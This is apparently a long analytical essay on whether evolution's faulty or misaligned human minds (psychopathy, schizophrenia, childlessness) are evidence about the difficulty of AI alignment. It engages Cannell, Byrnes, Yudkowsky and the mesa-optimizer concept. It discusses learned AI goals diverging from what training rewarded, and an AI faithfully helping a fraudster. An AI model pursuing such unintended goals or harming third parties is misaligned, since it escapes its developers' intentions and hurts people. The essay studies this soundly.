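# What the failures of evolved minds show about building aligned AI

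## The argument that faulty human brains count against aligned AI

AI alignment is the problem of building artificial minds that pursue what a stated party wants, such as a developer, a user or humanity at large. Nobody knows how hard this will be for minds far more capable than people, so people who debate it look for precedents, and evolution is the obvious one. Natural selection has been producing brains for more than 500 million years, and until recently human brains were the only known general intelligences. Most human brains work tolerably well, but some people have severe mental disorders, some feel very little for anyone else, and many healthy people have no interest in passing on their genes. Should that record worry the people who build AI?

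Jacob Cannell, who writes about neuroscience and AI, finds the evolutionary record encouraging. *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* (Cannell, 2022) proposes modelling artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system with roughly the breadth of a human mind) on the brain and testing it in sealed simulated worlds before release. His confidence comes partly from his view that evolution faced a version of the alignment problem. In his account, an animal learns well if it has a general drive towards "empowerment", meaning control over its own future, but an animal with only that drive would pile up food and power and rarely spend any of it on sex or children. Cannell argues that evolution tempered the drive, largely through empathy and love. He concludes that evolution "approximately solved" alignment and that engineers can do the same, only better.

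Cannell acknowledges that some animals and people fail to reproduce because their brains pursue other things, but he thinks these cases are rare, since selection works against them. In footnote 76, he explains why he considers it irrelevant that evolution sometimes produces brains that are "unaligned or broken".

### The objection

Cannell never spells out the objection he is answering. Something like this fits his replies:

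1. Evolution had vast stretches of time and an enormous number of trials in which to get brains right.
2. It still produces many minds that are faulty, or that pursue something other than the spread of their genes.
3. People who design AI face a comparable task.
4. So they should expect comparable failures.

This is an argument from analogy, and it depends mostly on premise 3. Premise 1 strengthens it, because if half a billion years of trials left this many faults, a company with a few years and a handful of attempts seems badly placed to avoid them. Premise 2 leaves open how common faulty minds are. The objector needs there to be "many", Cannell grants that they occur "sometimes", and the footnote gives no figure that would settle this.

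The conclusion is also ambiguous. "Comparable failures" could mean that nobody can build an aligned mind, which does not follow from the premises, because evolution has made some decent people. It could mean that a few AI systems will go wrong, which hardly anyone denies. The intermediate claim is the one worth arguing about, that a process for making artificial minds will produce bad ones at a worrying rate, even when capable people run it.

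Cannell names no one who holds this view, and it is hard to find an author who defends the argument in quite this form. He seems to be answering in advance a natural thought he expects readers to have. Commenters on the forums where he publishes do remark that humans are not reliably safe for other humans, but the closest published arguments use faulty or peculiar human minds for other purposes.

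Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, use sociopaths and sadists to ask whether human preferences are the right target for AI, a question that would remain even if the target were easy to hit. A discussion under *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* includes the complaint that human-like behaviour makes a "base model" (a network trained only to predict human text) an unaligned and awkward starting point. On this view, the model picks up the faults of evolved minds by imitation, so the argument doesn't require evolution to resemble engineering. *Human Values Are Contingent*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues from healthy people instead. It traces friendship to the need for allies in a tribe and presents humanity's higher ideals as products of a particular primate history.

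The animals alive today descend from the few lineages whose drives happened to work. Countless other creatures pursued the wrong things and left no offspring, and AI developers cannot risk a comparable number of failures. This warning is a better argument than the one about faulty living brains, because it does not depend on how many people today are ill or cruel. But evolution solves every problem by mass trial and error, even the easy ones, so the number of failures is a poor guide to how hard a problem would be for someone who could think about it.

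Optimists also argue by counting minds. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Steven Byrnes (2026), a researcher who works on the safety of brain-like AI, has an imaginary optimist point out that close to 100% of known minds, human beings and language models alike, are not ruthless sociopaths, and ask why artificial superintelligence (ASI) would be different. Byrnes replies that evolution gave humans social instincts, and that the kind of AI he has in mind will lack them unless somebody works out how to put them in. If kind humans are weak evidence about AI because a different process made them, then so are the cruel or disordered humans a pessimist might cite. Both sides need to show that the processes are alike before they use such counts as evidence.

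### Cannell's four replies

The four replies attack different parts of the argument, and each gets its own test further on.

Cannell first argues by analogy that "my broken laptop is not evidence that turing machines do not work." A Turing machine is the mathematical model of a general-purpose computer that Alan Turing described in 1936. In the same way, one person's psychosis does not show that the human brain's design is incapable of sanity or kindness. This is right, but it only answers people who think an aligned mind is impossible, and the best-known pessimists don't think that. In *AGI Ruin*, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) expressly denies that anything about alignment is impossible in principle. He thinks people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, but he worries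 about having to do it without one.

Cannell's second reply is that evolution "only needs some high functioning offspring for success". A lineage continues if enough of its members reproduce, even if the rest fail. Selection therefore doesn't work towards eliminating every faulty mind, and the objection is wrong to treat each one as a failed attempt. The number of failures may reflect how many a lineage can survive more than how hard it is to make a good brain. This is obviously true for cod, which lay millions of eggs, but it needs more argument for humans, who raise a few children with great effort.

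Cannell also says that engineers are copying the brain in its "most ideal perfected forms", and he suggests a cross between Jesus and the mathematician John von Neumann as the model. If engineers are copying the best brains, the faults of the average or worst brain hardly matter. This reply assumes that engineers can recognise the best people and find out what made them so. Genes and upbringing will both be part of the explanation, and neither is easy to infer from the adult.

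Finally, evolution searches blindly through genetic changes, while engineers can inspect a system, form a theory about what went wrong and change one part on purpose. In Cannell's own plan, human judges read the agents' thoughts, and engineers copy a useful circuit from one trained agent into the next, which evolution could never do. This reply weakens premise 3 the most, but it also needs the most care, because engineers set up an automatic process that produces a modern neural network rather than writing the network line by line. How blind that process is, and which part of it corresponds to evolution, depends on some basic facts about both.

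### How selection makes a mind

Natural selection needs variation, inheritance and differences in reproduction. Offspring vary because copying DNA introduces errors (mutations) and because sex reshuffles the genes of two parents. Much of this variation is inherited. If a gene variant tends to make its carriers leave more offspring than their rivals, it becomes more common in the next generation. Over many generations, this process can produce an eye or a brain. No step involves foresight, and a variant's success depends only on how much its carriers reproduce relative to their rivals.

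Biologists call that score inclusive genetic fitness: how well an organism spreads its genes, both through its own offspring and through help given to relatives, who carry many of the same genes. William Hamilton put the second part into a formula in 1964. A gene for helping a relative tends to spread when

*r* × *b* > *c*,

where *c* is the cost to the helper, *b* is the benefit to the relative (both in expected offspring) and *r* is their relatedness. For full siblings *r* is one half, so giving up one expected child pays, in genetic terms, if it brings a sibling more than two. Concern for kin can therefore evolve by the same process as teeth.

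Genes build a brain that learns, rather than steering behaviour from moment to moment. They could not specify the finished brain in detail. Byrnes (2022), in *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety*, puts the human genome at about 25,000 genes, while Cannell puts the brain at around a hundred trillion synapses (the connections between nerve cells), or about four billion per gene. The genome can instead supply a general plan for the brain, a way of learning, and innate drives such as hunger and the avoidance of pain. Byrnes likens the drives to a reward function, the part of a learning system that scores how things are going. He estimates that describing the human one might take a few thousand lines of rough code, which Cannell finds reasonable.

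The drives have to rely on crude signals because no sense organ can detect fitness. Mice seem to have an innate detector for birds of prey, but according to Byrnes it responds to any expanding dark blob in the upper visual field. Sweetness likewise served as a signal of nourishment for human ancestors. A signal like this is called a proxy. The mind pursues or avoids it, and doing so usually aided reproduction in the environment where the mind evolved.

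In 1991 the computer scientists David Ackley and Michael Littman built a small computer model of this arrangement. Its creatures lived among food, obstacles and predators, and each had two neural networks. One chose actions and changed with experience. The other evaluated how well things were going, and its settings came from the creature's simulated genes and stayed fixed for life. The environment itself supplied no rewards. A creature whose genes scored predators as good would learn efficiently to approach them, and would die without passing on those genes. Over generations, selection kept the evaluation networks that guided learning better.

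### How engineers train one

An artificial neural network is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers in it, its weights. At the start the weights are more or less random and so is the output. Training needs a measure of error, usually called the loss *L*. For a language model this might be how little probability the network gave to the word that actually came next in a text. Gradient descent then works out, for each weight *w*, how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly, and moves the weight the other way:

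*w*(new) = *w*(old) − *η* × ∂*L*/∂*w*

Here *η* is a small step size. If a weight is 0.80, the slope is 2 and the step size is 0.01, the new weight is 0.78. The computer updates every weight this way at once, over and over. Natural selection has no equivalent of the slope, which gradient descent uses to calculate a direction of improvement for each weight. Selection can only favour whichever whole organisms did better.

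Engineers can train the network to imitate people by predicting what they write or do, or they can use reinforcement learning, in which the network acts, receives a numerical reward and becomes more likely to repeat whatever preceded a high score. Byrnes thinks this choice matters a great deal for safety, because a system that imitates people starts out with some of their restraint, while one that searches for high reward uses any means that works.

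In both evolution and training, then, an outer process shapes a mind that acts on its own judgment. Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced the standard terms for this in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019). They called the outer process the base optimizer. If training produces a network that itself searches for ways to reach some goal, that network is a mesa-optimizer, and its goal may differ from the one the training rewarded. They used natural selection as their example of a base optimizer and the human brain as their example of a mesa-optimizer.

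Two years later, Byrnes objected to relying on that illustration. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, he expects engineers to design AGI's learning method themselves, as they have designed nearly every other learning method, and he compares biology and AI differently.

| In biology | If evolution is like a training run | If the genome is like program code |
|---|---|---|
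| Natural selection | Gradient descent | The engineers who write the code |
| Learning within a lifetime | Something the finished network does in use | The training run |
| An adult human | The finished network in use | The finished network |

Premise 3 looks quite different in the two right-hand columns. If evolution corresponds to gradient descent, a faulty brain resembles a bad result from the kind of process that AI companies rely on, and the objection has some force. If the engineers take evolution's place, evolution's blindness is no longer part of the comparison, as Cannell's last reply requires. The faulty brain is then one that learned badly from its code and its experience, and engineers can make mistakes in both. Byrnes says he has no idea whether his version makes safe AGI easier or harder to reach.

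### A better-known argument from evolution

Most writers who cite evolution as a warning about AI make a different argument. A character in the dialogue *The Standard Analogy* offers as empirical evidence that evolution optimised humans only for inclusive genetic fitness, yet humans care about other things. *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* illustrates this with parental love. Parents would probably still love their children if the children somehow gave up their genomes, and love and fitness can diverge more as life becomes less like it was on the ancestral savanna. Cannell disputes this argument too in *Evolution Solved Alignment*, arguing that human intelligence has been enormously successful by evolution's own measure.

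The better-known argument is about brains in good working order. If medicine abolished every mental disorder and nobody was ever cruel again, that argument would keep its evidence, since healthy, kind people would still use contraception. The argument from faulty brains would lose most of its evidence. If instead all healthy people wanted as many descendants as possible, but one person in a hundred still developed a psychosis, only the argument from faulty brains would still have evidence behind it. Cannell's phrase "unaligned or broken" covers both sorts of case, but his comparison with a laptop is fair only for faults such as psychosis. It doesn't suit a contented adult who would rather not have children, because nothing in that person has stopped working.

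## Broken minds, misaligned minds, and aligned with whom

A *broken* mind has a part that fails to do what selection or a designer put it there to do. A *misaligned* mind competently pursues ends that some stated party does not want. Many people have one problem without the other. A woman who hears voices may love her family as much as anyone does, and a successful swindler may have an excellent brain. The two problems can also occur together. If an injury removed only the discomfort most people feel at another's pain, the injured person would keep every other ability but lose one of the main reasons to be kind.

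It is not much use to call a mind broken without knowing what its parts are for, or to call it misaligned without saying with whom.

### What makes a mind faulty

In 1992 Jerome Wakefield proposed that a mental disorder is a "harmful dysfunction". A dysfunction occurs when a mechanism fails to do what natural selection shaped it to do, and whether the result is harmful is a value judgment. Wakefield requires both dysfunction and harm, so a grieving widow who suffers has no disorder if grief is how a healthy mind responds to loss.

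In *Health as a Theoretical Concept*, Christopher Boorse (1977) tried to define disease without any value judgment. He compares an organism with others of the same species, sex and age group. The normal function of a part is the contribution it typically makes, within that group, to its owner's survival and reproduction. A disease is an internal state that reduces some functional ability below typical efficiency. Boorse admits that how far below is a matter of convention. Only shortfalls count, so a marathon runner's unusual heart is healthy.

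The two accounts differ on some cases. Boorse counts early cirrhosis as a disease even while the patient feels fine, because part of the liver already works less well than is typical. Wakefield requires harm as well as dysfunction, and Wakefield (2014) discusses benign disorders and symptomless carriers of disease when comparing the two accounts.

Lilienfeld and Marino (1995), in *Mental Disorder as a Roschian Concept*, object that many mental functions are neutral by-products of adaptations rather than adaptations themselves. Reading is an example. Writing is only about five thousand years old, so natural selection can hardly have designed a mechanism for reading it, yet something seems to be wrong with an intelligent child who cannot learn to read. Wakefield could reply that an older mechanism that reading uses, such as vision or speech, has failed, but he would have to identify that failure.

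Engineers have an easier standard for a mind they build, since they can check each part against what they meant it to do. They would need that standard if every copy of a model had the same flaw, because the flaw would be typical of the copies and a comparison like Boorse's would miss it.

Boorse measures health by survival and reproduction, and Wakefield measures function by what selection favoured in the past. Neither account requires a healthy mind to be good for anyone else, which is what matters most for the argument about AI. A count of mental disorders is therefore a poor guide to how many minds are dangerous to other people.

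### Three relations called alignment

People in this debate use "alignment" for at least three relations. One is between a brain and its genes. Genes have no goals, so "alignment" here is shorthand for whether the things a mind pursues tend to spread its genes. Even that is hard to measure. A contributor to the online debate *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* points out that each brain pursues its own complicated proxy for fitness, which nobody can write down and compare with fitness itself. They propose looking instead at the overall effects of human brains on the world.

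Another relation is between a mind and the people around it, and concerns whether the mind gives any weight to what happens to them. Cannell's optimism draws on both relations, but this is the one he hopes to reproduce in machines.

The last relation is between a mind and the intentions of whoever designed it. Humans have never stood in this relation to evolution, because evolution has no intentions. An AI developer does have intentions and must turn them into something a training process can score. This can produce two mismatches. The training may reward something other than what the developer wants, which has no parallel in evolution. The finished mind may also pursue something other than what the training rewarded, and evolution can illustrate this second mismatch.

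An AI that is aligned with one party can be bad for another. If it faithfully helps a fraudster, it is aligned with its user but bad for the fraudster's victims. If it refuses, it fails the user, and whether it also fails the developer depends on what the developer intended. An AI perfectly aligned with one of the sadists Dale and Saad worry about would be horrific.

### Five cases

| Case | Spread of the person's genes | Other people | Is anything broken? |
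|---|---|---|---|
| A childless woman who devotes her life to strangers | Failure | Success | No |
| A man with hundreds of children by sperm donation | Great success | Little effect, unless he deceives clinics or families | No |
| A charming psychopath with many children | Success | Failure | Disputed |
| A person with schizophrenia | Usually failure | Often no failure; the illness mostly hurts the person who has it | Yes |
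| A parent who kills a newborn in a famine | Possibly success | Fails the newborn, may save its siblings | Not necessarily |

The childless altruist is healthy even by Boorse's standard, which includes reproduction. Boorse defines health as each part being ready to do its job on typical occasions, and she could have had children if she had wanted them. Her genes might still have gained if she had helped relatives instead of strangers, but by Hamilton's rule she would have had to help them a great deal.

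A result can reveal very little about the mind behind it. The sperm donor's genes spread far more widely than most people's, but he may have donated for the money, or because he liked feeling generous. If alignment is a match between what a mind pursues and some target, his mind is no better aligned with his genes than the altruist's, and his genes spread further because he happened to live near a fertility clinic.

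In the famine case, suppose, with invented numbers, that a mother has two older children, each with an 80% chance of surviving if she gives up her newborn. If she nurses it, the newborn has a 10% chance and the older children's chances fall to 50%. She can expect 1.6 surviving children if she gives it up and 1.1 if she doesn't. Selection could therefore favour a mind capable of giving up a newborn under extreme scarcity, and the mother may have an ordinary capacity for love and grieve for the rest of her life. If she had killed the child during a psychosis after the birth, the same act would have come from a broken mind.

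Schizophrenia is more clearly a case of something being broken. It can cause delusions, hallucinations and disordered thinking, and its risk factors include malnutrition or infection in the mother during pregnancy and complications at birth, all of which can disturb a developing brain. The illness also greatly reduces reproduction. *Fertility among Norwegian Women and Men with Mental Disorders* (2025) gives simulated averages of 0.36 children for women with schizophrenia and 0.16 for men by age 45, with 77% of the women and 89% of the men childless. Relatives who carry some of the same gene variants don't have nearly enough children to make up for the loss, according to the studies reviewed in *Reduced Fertility in Patients' Families Is Consistent with the Sexual Selection Model*.

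None of this makes a person with schizophrenia hostile or indifferent to others. Someone who barricades the door against imaginary assassins may be trying to protect their family.

### How common psychopathy and schizophrenia are

Psychopathy is a personality pattern that combines callousness, manipulation and impulsive, antisocial behaviour. *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population* (Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues, 2021) pooled 15 studies of adults outside prisons and clinics, with 11,497 participants in 16 samples. The overall prevalence estimate was 4.5%, but individual samples ranged from 0 to 21%. The pooled estimate was 1.2% for studies that used the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R) or a version of it, and 5.4% for studies that used other instruments, mostly self-report questionnaires.

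The instruments differ a good deal. For the PCL-R, an assessor interviews the person, consults files and scores 20 items, with a maximum of 40 points and a usual threshold of 30. Robert Hare developed it with prisoners, and some items concern juvenile delinquency and revoked parole, so a callous person with a clean record scores lower. Some of the questionnaire studies used a looser criterion, and two counted every student who scored 3 or more on at least eight of sixteen items.

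The pooled figure also varied with the type of sample, from 1.9% in community samples to 8.1% among university students and 12.9% among people recruited through organisations, though the last figure comes from only 668 people in three studies. When Sanz-García and colleagues analysed instrument and type of sample together, the type of sample still made a significant difference, while the effect of the instrument narrowly missed significance. Seven of the sixteen samples were of students, so 4.5% is probably too high for adults in general. The community and PCL-R figures are better guides, but both are very uncertain, with confidence intervals that reach zero.

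Most of the evidence also suggests that psychopathy is a matter of degree. If it is, its prevalence depends on where researchers draw the line, as with tallness. Sanz-García, Peña Fernández and colleagues (2022), in *Prevalence of psychopathy in a community sample of Spanish adults*, applied six definitions to the same 682 people and got consistently low figures. But they counted traits that lay a standard deviation from the sample's own average, a method that could hardly produce a high figure in any population.

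Estimates for schizophrenia agree better. *Global, regional, and national burden of schizophrenia* (2026) uses modelled data from the Global Burden of Disease project to estimate that 23.2 million people had the disorder in 2021, or about 0.28% of people of all ages after adjustment for age structure (uncertainty range 0.23 to 0.33%). *The global cost of schizophrenia* (2026) gives 0.39% for 2019, mainly because it divides a similar number of patients by the adult population alone. Both percentages include only people who have the disorder at a given time, so the share who develop it at some point in their lives is higher.

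### Whether psychopathy is a disorder or an adaptation

Hervey Cleckley, the psychiatrist whose 1941 book shaped the modern idea of the psychopath, was sure that psychopaths have a serious defect. Some evolutionary psychologists think psychopathy may instead be an evolved strategy. Someone who cheats and moves on can do well among trusting, cooperative people, but if cheats become common, they run short of people to exploit and lose their advantage. Biologists call this negative frequency-dependent selection, meaning that a trait becomes less advantageous as it becomes more common.

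A simple model shows how it could hold a trait at a low level. Suppose an exploiter gains *g* from meeting a cooperator and nothing from meeting another exploiter, and that living this way costs *k* in lost allies and reprisals. If a share *p* of the population are exploiters, their average advantage is

*g* × (1 − *p*) − *k*.

The advantage falls to zero when *p* = 1 − *k*/*g*. Exploiters become more common below that share and less common above it. To hold them at 2% of the population, *k* has to be 98% of *g*. The strategy would then be only barely advantageous, and psychopaths' lives would show nearly as much damage as benefit. So we can't tell whether psychopathy is an adaptation from its rarity or from the damage in many psychopaths' lives.

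Glenn, Kurzban and Raine (2011), in *Evolutionary theory and psychopathy*, compared two models that treat psychopathy as an adaptive strategy with one that attributes it to accumulated harmful mutations. They found the evidence too weak to choose between them. Researchers have since looked at three kinds of evidence, but choosing is still hard.

If psychopaths follow an evolved strategy, they should tend to spare people who share their genes. In *Nepotistic Patterns of Violent Psychopathy* (2012), Krupp and colleagues found that psychopathy was associated with less violence against genetic relatives. Critics replied that psychopathy is associated with other disorders, and Krupp, Sewall and colleagues defended their interpretation in *Psychopathy, adaptation, and disorder* (2013). Part of the pattern may arise because psychopathic offenders commit more goal-directed crimes, such as robbery,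 than other offenders do, and people rarely rob their relatives.

Pullman, Refaie and colleagues (2021), in *Is Psychopathy a Mental Disorder or an Adaptation?*, used handedness as a rough sign of disturbed brain development. People with schizophrenia are left-handed or mixed-handed more often than healthy people (standardised difference *d* of about 0.24). If psychopathy is a disorder of brain development, psychopaths should be too. Pullman and colleagues pooled 16 comparisons covering 1,818 people and found no significant difference in handedness in community samples (*d* = 0.14), among offenders (0.09) or among psychiatric patients (−0.10). They concluded that there was no support for the disorder model.

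That conclusion is too strong for the data. The confidence interval for the community samples runs from −0.04 to 0.32, so it includes a difference as large as the one for schizophrenia. It still barely includes that difference after Pullman and colleagues reduce the weight of one very large study. They also report that offenders who scored high on the callous and manipulative side of psychopathy were less often left-handed or mixed-handed, as the adaptation model predicts. But they find this only after excluding as an outlier a study that supplied 420 of the 626 participants. With that study included, the difference is small and in the opposite direction. They acknowledge that there were few samples, and that nobody had made the most useful comparison, between psychopaths and people with a major mental illness.

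The third kind of evidence is the number of children. *Is it good to be bad?* (Ene, Wong and Salali, 2022) reviewed such studies and found signs of a trade-off, in which psychopathic traits may help fertility while harming other components of fitness. In a newer survey, *Adaptiveness of dark personalities*, Međedović and Hromatko (2025) measured psychopathy and sadism by questionnaire in 690 Croatian adults. Sadism was associated with fewer children in every analysis. Psychopathy by itself was uncorrelated with the number of children (−0.01). It predicted more children only when they held sadism, other dark traits and social background constant, and they describe this result as less robust than the one for sadism. Because psychopathy and sadism correlate at 0.55, the regression partly describes people who have high psychopathy but unusually little sadism for that level, and they may not be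 the people the theory is about. The theory also applies mainly to men, but the survey found no difference between the sexes.

Even a solid link would be weak evidence about the past, because contraception and child support have changed what it takes to have many children. The question is open and may not have a single answer. Pullman and colleagues note that any adaptation can be harmful at its extreme, just as bones can be too dense, so moderate callousness could be a strategy while severe psychopathy could be a disorder.

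Cannell's comparison with the laptop depends on whether psychopathy is a defect or an adaptation. If a psychopath's brain has lost something, it is like a broken laptop, though the fault is unusually dangerous because it leaves charm and planning intact. If the brain is working as selection shaped it, nothing is broken and the comparison fails. The answer also matters to anyone who plans to copy the brain's circuits for kindness.

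### Which of these cases bear on AI

Whether evolution still produces many bad minds depends on what "bad" means. If it means uninterested in having descendants, there are many, and a lot of these people treat others well. If it means callous, there are far fewer, perhaps one or two adults in a hundred. Adding the two groups together would produce a large number that doesn't support any particular conclusion.

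The childless altruist is a warning about AI only if evolution corresponds to a training run. For anyone asking whether a mind can care about strangers, she is the most encouraging example in the table. The sperm donor provides little reassurance on either reading, because his reproductive success depends on a technology his ancestors didn't have and is almost no evidence of his aims.

The psychopath and the famine parent are both evidence about whether broadly human minds treat others well. The famine parent may be the more worrying case because it requires no rare disorder. A person can be affectionate and dependable for decades and still have limits that only desperate circumstances reveal. An AI modeled on human affection might have similar limits, and tests in comfortable conditions would not find them.

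Nobody designed the five people, so none of them departs from a designer's intentions. The objector's conclusion about AI developers also depends on the premise that developers face a task comparable to evolution's, and the five cases cannot establish that.

Schizophrenia has the least to do with aims. An AI with a comparable fault would misjudge what is real, which could be very dangerous even if all its aims were good. Schizophrenia is more useful for testing how thoroughly an outer process removes its own defects. Men with the condition have an average of 0.16 children, so on the face of it, it should have disappeared long ago, yet it persists.

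## Why natural selection leaves faulty minds in every generation

Selection can still affect the failure rate even if evolution "only needs some high functioning offspring", as Cannell writes in the second reply in *LOVE in a simbox is all you need*. Schizophrenia is also a bad example of what Cannell has in mind.

Suppose that carriers of some genome have *n* offspring each, and that a fraction *f* of the offspring fail to reproduce. Whether the genome spreads depends on the average number that succeed:

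*W* = *n* × (1 − *f*).

Natural selection can favour a type with a 60% failure rate over one with no failures, if the first type has enough offspring. Suppose one type of parent has ten offspring, six of which fail, while another has three, none of which fail. The first has four successful offspring and the second has three. If offspring take after their parents, the first type grows by a third relative to the second in every generation, and almost eighteenfold over ten generations.

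If both parents instead have ten offspring, and six of the first parent's fail but only five of the second's, the second has more successes, five to four. So selection reduces failures when doing so has no other drawback. If it means fewer births, the outcome depends on how many fewer. A parent with no failures would need at least five offspring to beat one with four successes out of ten. Cannell's phrase accurately describes what a lineage needs to survive, but it leaves out competition with other lineages.

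Humans raise few children but conceive many more. In a 1988 study, Allen Wilcox and colleagues tested daily urine samples from 221 women who were trying to conceive. They detected 198 pregnancies, of which 31% ended in loss, mostly before any ordinary clinical sign of pregnancy. The test missed embryos that died before implanting in the womb. Gavin Jarvis reviewed the wider evidence in 2016 and estimated that 40 to 60% of fertilised eggs never lead to a birth.

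These failures only slightly reduce the number of children a mother has. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she would have a child every 36 months if every conception succeeded, and that each early loss delays the next birth by three months. If half her conceptions fail, she has one loss per birth on average and a child every 39 months, which reduces her births by about 8%.

Cannell's reasoning explains miscarriages well, but the persistence of schizophrenia needs another explanation. Schizophrenia usually begins in the late teens or early adulthood, after a family has spent many years feeding and teaching the person who falls ill, so few failures harm a lineage more.

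### New mutations replace the ones that selection removes

Faulty minds appear in every generation partly because of errors in copying genes. According to *The evolution of personality disorders*, each person is born with about 70 new mutations, and around half of human genes play some part in the nervous system. Selection removes harmful variants while mutation supplies more. The frequency at which the two rates are equal is called the mutation-selection balance.

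Take a dominant variant, meaning that one copy is enough to do harm. Let *u* be the chance that a normal copy of the gene mutates into the harmful form between parent and child, *s* the fraction by which the variant reduces a carrier's reproduction, and *q* the variant's frequency among all copies of the gene. While the variant is rare, nearly every copy sits in a person who has just one, so selection removes a fraction *s* of the copies in each generation and the frequency falls by *sq*. Nearly all the other copies are normal, so mutation raises the frequency by about *u*. The frequency holds steady when *sq* = *u*, or

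*q* ≈ *u*/*s*.

A plausible mutation rate for one gene is 1 in 100,000. Data on schizophrenia give an estimate of *s*. *Fecundity of Patients With Schizophrenia, Autism, Bipolar Disorder, Depression, Anorexia Nervosa* (Power, Kyaga and colleagues, 2013) used Swedish registers to count the children of 2.3 million people born between 1950 and 1970. People with schizophrenia had 0.61 children on average, 65% fewer than the cohort average of 1.76. A dominant variant that always caused an illness with this effect on fertility would settle at a frequency of 0.00001/0.65, or about 0.000015. Everyone has two copies of the gene, so about 3 people in 100,000 would be ill.

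A recessive variant does harm only in people who have two copies. If people mate at random, that is a fraction *q*² of the population, and the frequency falls by about *sq*² in each generation. The balance is then *sq*² = *u*, or

*q* ≈ √(*u*/*s*).

With the same numbers, *q* is about 0.0039, roughly 250 times higher than before. Yet only about 1.5 people in 100,000 would be ill, because most copies are in healthy carriers, where selection cannot act on them. About one person in 130 would be a carrier. Phenylketonuria, which causes severe intellectual disability unless the child keeps to a special diet, is a recessive condition of this kind.

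In the dominant case, the share of people affected is 2*q*, and each of them loses a fraction *s* of normal reproduction. The total loss is 2*q* × *s* = 2*u*, which does not depend on how severe the illness is. A mild fault affects more people than a severe one because it persists for longer, but both reduce the population's reproduction by the same amount. That amount depends on how often DNA copying goes wrong and how many genes can cause the fault, so it provides little evidence about whether a good design for a brain was hard to find.

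### From one gene to thousands

Power and colleagues found schizophrenia in 0.80% of their cohort, about 260 times the share that the dominant model gives for a single gene, so one gene falls far short of explaining the disorder. Some mutations occur unusually often. About one baby in 4,000 is missing a particular stretch of chromosome 22, usually because of a new mutation, and roughly a quarter of people with this deletion develop schizophrenia. *Genomic findings in schizophrenia and their implications* points out that several such large deletions and duplications lie in mutation hotspots, where new cases quickly replace those that selection removes. Together, these mutations still account for only a small minority of patients.

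Keller and Miller (2006), in *Resolving the paradox of common, harmful, heritable mental disorders*, asked why such disorders persist when natural selection is so good at refining complex organs. They compared three explanations. The genetic variants behind the disorders might have been harmless to human ancestors. Selection might preserve the variants because they also bring some benefit, a process biologists call balancing selection. Or the disorders might result from the harmful mutations that inevitably build up across the thousands of genes that affect behaviour.

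Keller and Miller chose the last answer, mutation. The first would require that disorders as disabling as psychosis had almost no effect on how many children our ancestors had. The second should have left common variants that geneticists would already have found. They also noted that inbreeding and having an older father both raise the risk of mental disorder. Both findings fit mutation, because inbreeding brings together two copies of rare recessive variants and the sperm of older men carries more new mutations.

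The same journal published several replies. In *Are common, harmful, heritable mental disorders common relative to other such non-mental disorders*, Mayo and Leach (2006) accepted that mutation-selection balance was probably the main explanation but doubted that there was a paradox about minds. Type 1 diabetes, at 0.5%, and endometriosis, at 8 to 10%, are also common, heritable and bad for reproduction. If bodies go wrong as often as minds do, the number of mental disorders isn't evidence that minds are especially hard to build. Mayo and Leach also noted that type 1 diabetes in children has risen much too fast for genetic change to be the cause, and that Keller and Miller had no evidence that rates of mental disorder had been stable over time.

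Wakefield (2006) doubted the figures for a different reason, since surveys may count people who have no disorder. He also suggested that some true disorders come from unlucky combinations of normal, individually harmless variants. A person could then have a disorder without carrying any variant that selection would consistently remove.

Klimkeit and Bradshaw (2006) offered the most easily tested reply, that the genes behind a disorder may help a patient's relatives. *Genes for susceptibility to mental disorder are not mental disorder* (2006) also suggested that Keller and Miller had dismissed balancing selection too soon. If the genes do help relatives, patients' healthy brothers and sisters should have unusually many children.

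### What the brothers and sisters show

Power and colleagues compared how many children patients and their unaffected siblings had with how many other people of the same sex had. A ratio of 1 means an average number of children.

| Disorder | Men with it | Women with it | Unaffected brothers | Unaffected sisters | Predicted change per generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schizophrenia | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 1.02 | −25% |
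| Autism | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.94 | No clear difference | −28% |
| Anorexia nervosa | 0.54 | 0.81 | No clear difference | No clear difference | −10% |
| Bipolar disorder | 0.75 | 0.85 | No clear difference | 1.03 | −6% |
| Substance abuse | 0.78 | 0.92 | 1.03 | 1.05 | −3% |
| Depression | 0.93 | No clear difference | 1.01 | 1.04 | +1% |

The last column takes patients and unaffected siblings together and compares their share of the cohort with their share of the next generation's children.

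In Sweden, the siblings of people with schizophrenia did not have nearly enough extra children to make up for the patients having fewer. Each patient had about 1.15 fewer children than average, and there were about one and a half unaffected siblings per patient. To compensate, each sibling would have needed about 0.76 extra children, or 1.43 times the average. Sisters had 1.02 times the average, and even that advantage disappeared when Power and colleagues allowed for other disorders the patients also had. Brothers had slightly fewer children than average.

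Depression looks different, and Power and colleagues suggest that balancing selection may maintain it. That is possible, but something in a shared upbringing could also make one sibling depressed and lead another to have a large family. *Fertility among Norwegian Women and Men with Mental Disorders* suggests that depression may reduce fertility. In its simulations, women with depression have 1.34 children, against 1.60 for women with no recorded disorder, and men have 0.90 against 1.41. These figures probably exaggerate the reduction, because the simulated people see a doctor about depression in every year of their reproductive lives. The Swedish figures may understate it, since they include anyone who ever had the diagnosis, even a parent who first became ill after the children had grown up.

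All these figures describe modern countries. Medication can reduce fertility, and Sweden sterilised some psychiatric patients until the 1970s. *Fitness consequences of depressive symptoms vary between generations* found that the reproductive effects of depressive symptoms changed between generations of women even within the twentieth century. The small differences in the table may therefore be a poor guide to the distant past. A loss as large as the one for schizophrenia is harder to dismiss, especially since psychosis would have made it hard to find a mate in most societies.

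### How harmful variants become common

If schizophrenia declined by 25% in each generation, about 6% of it would be left after ten. It hasn't declined like that, and new mutations of large effect explain only part of the difference. Geneticists have found that much of the inherited risk of schizophrenia comes from common variants, each with a tiny effect, although Keller and Miller had expected most risk variants to be rare.

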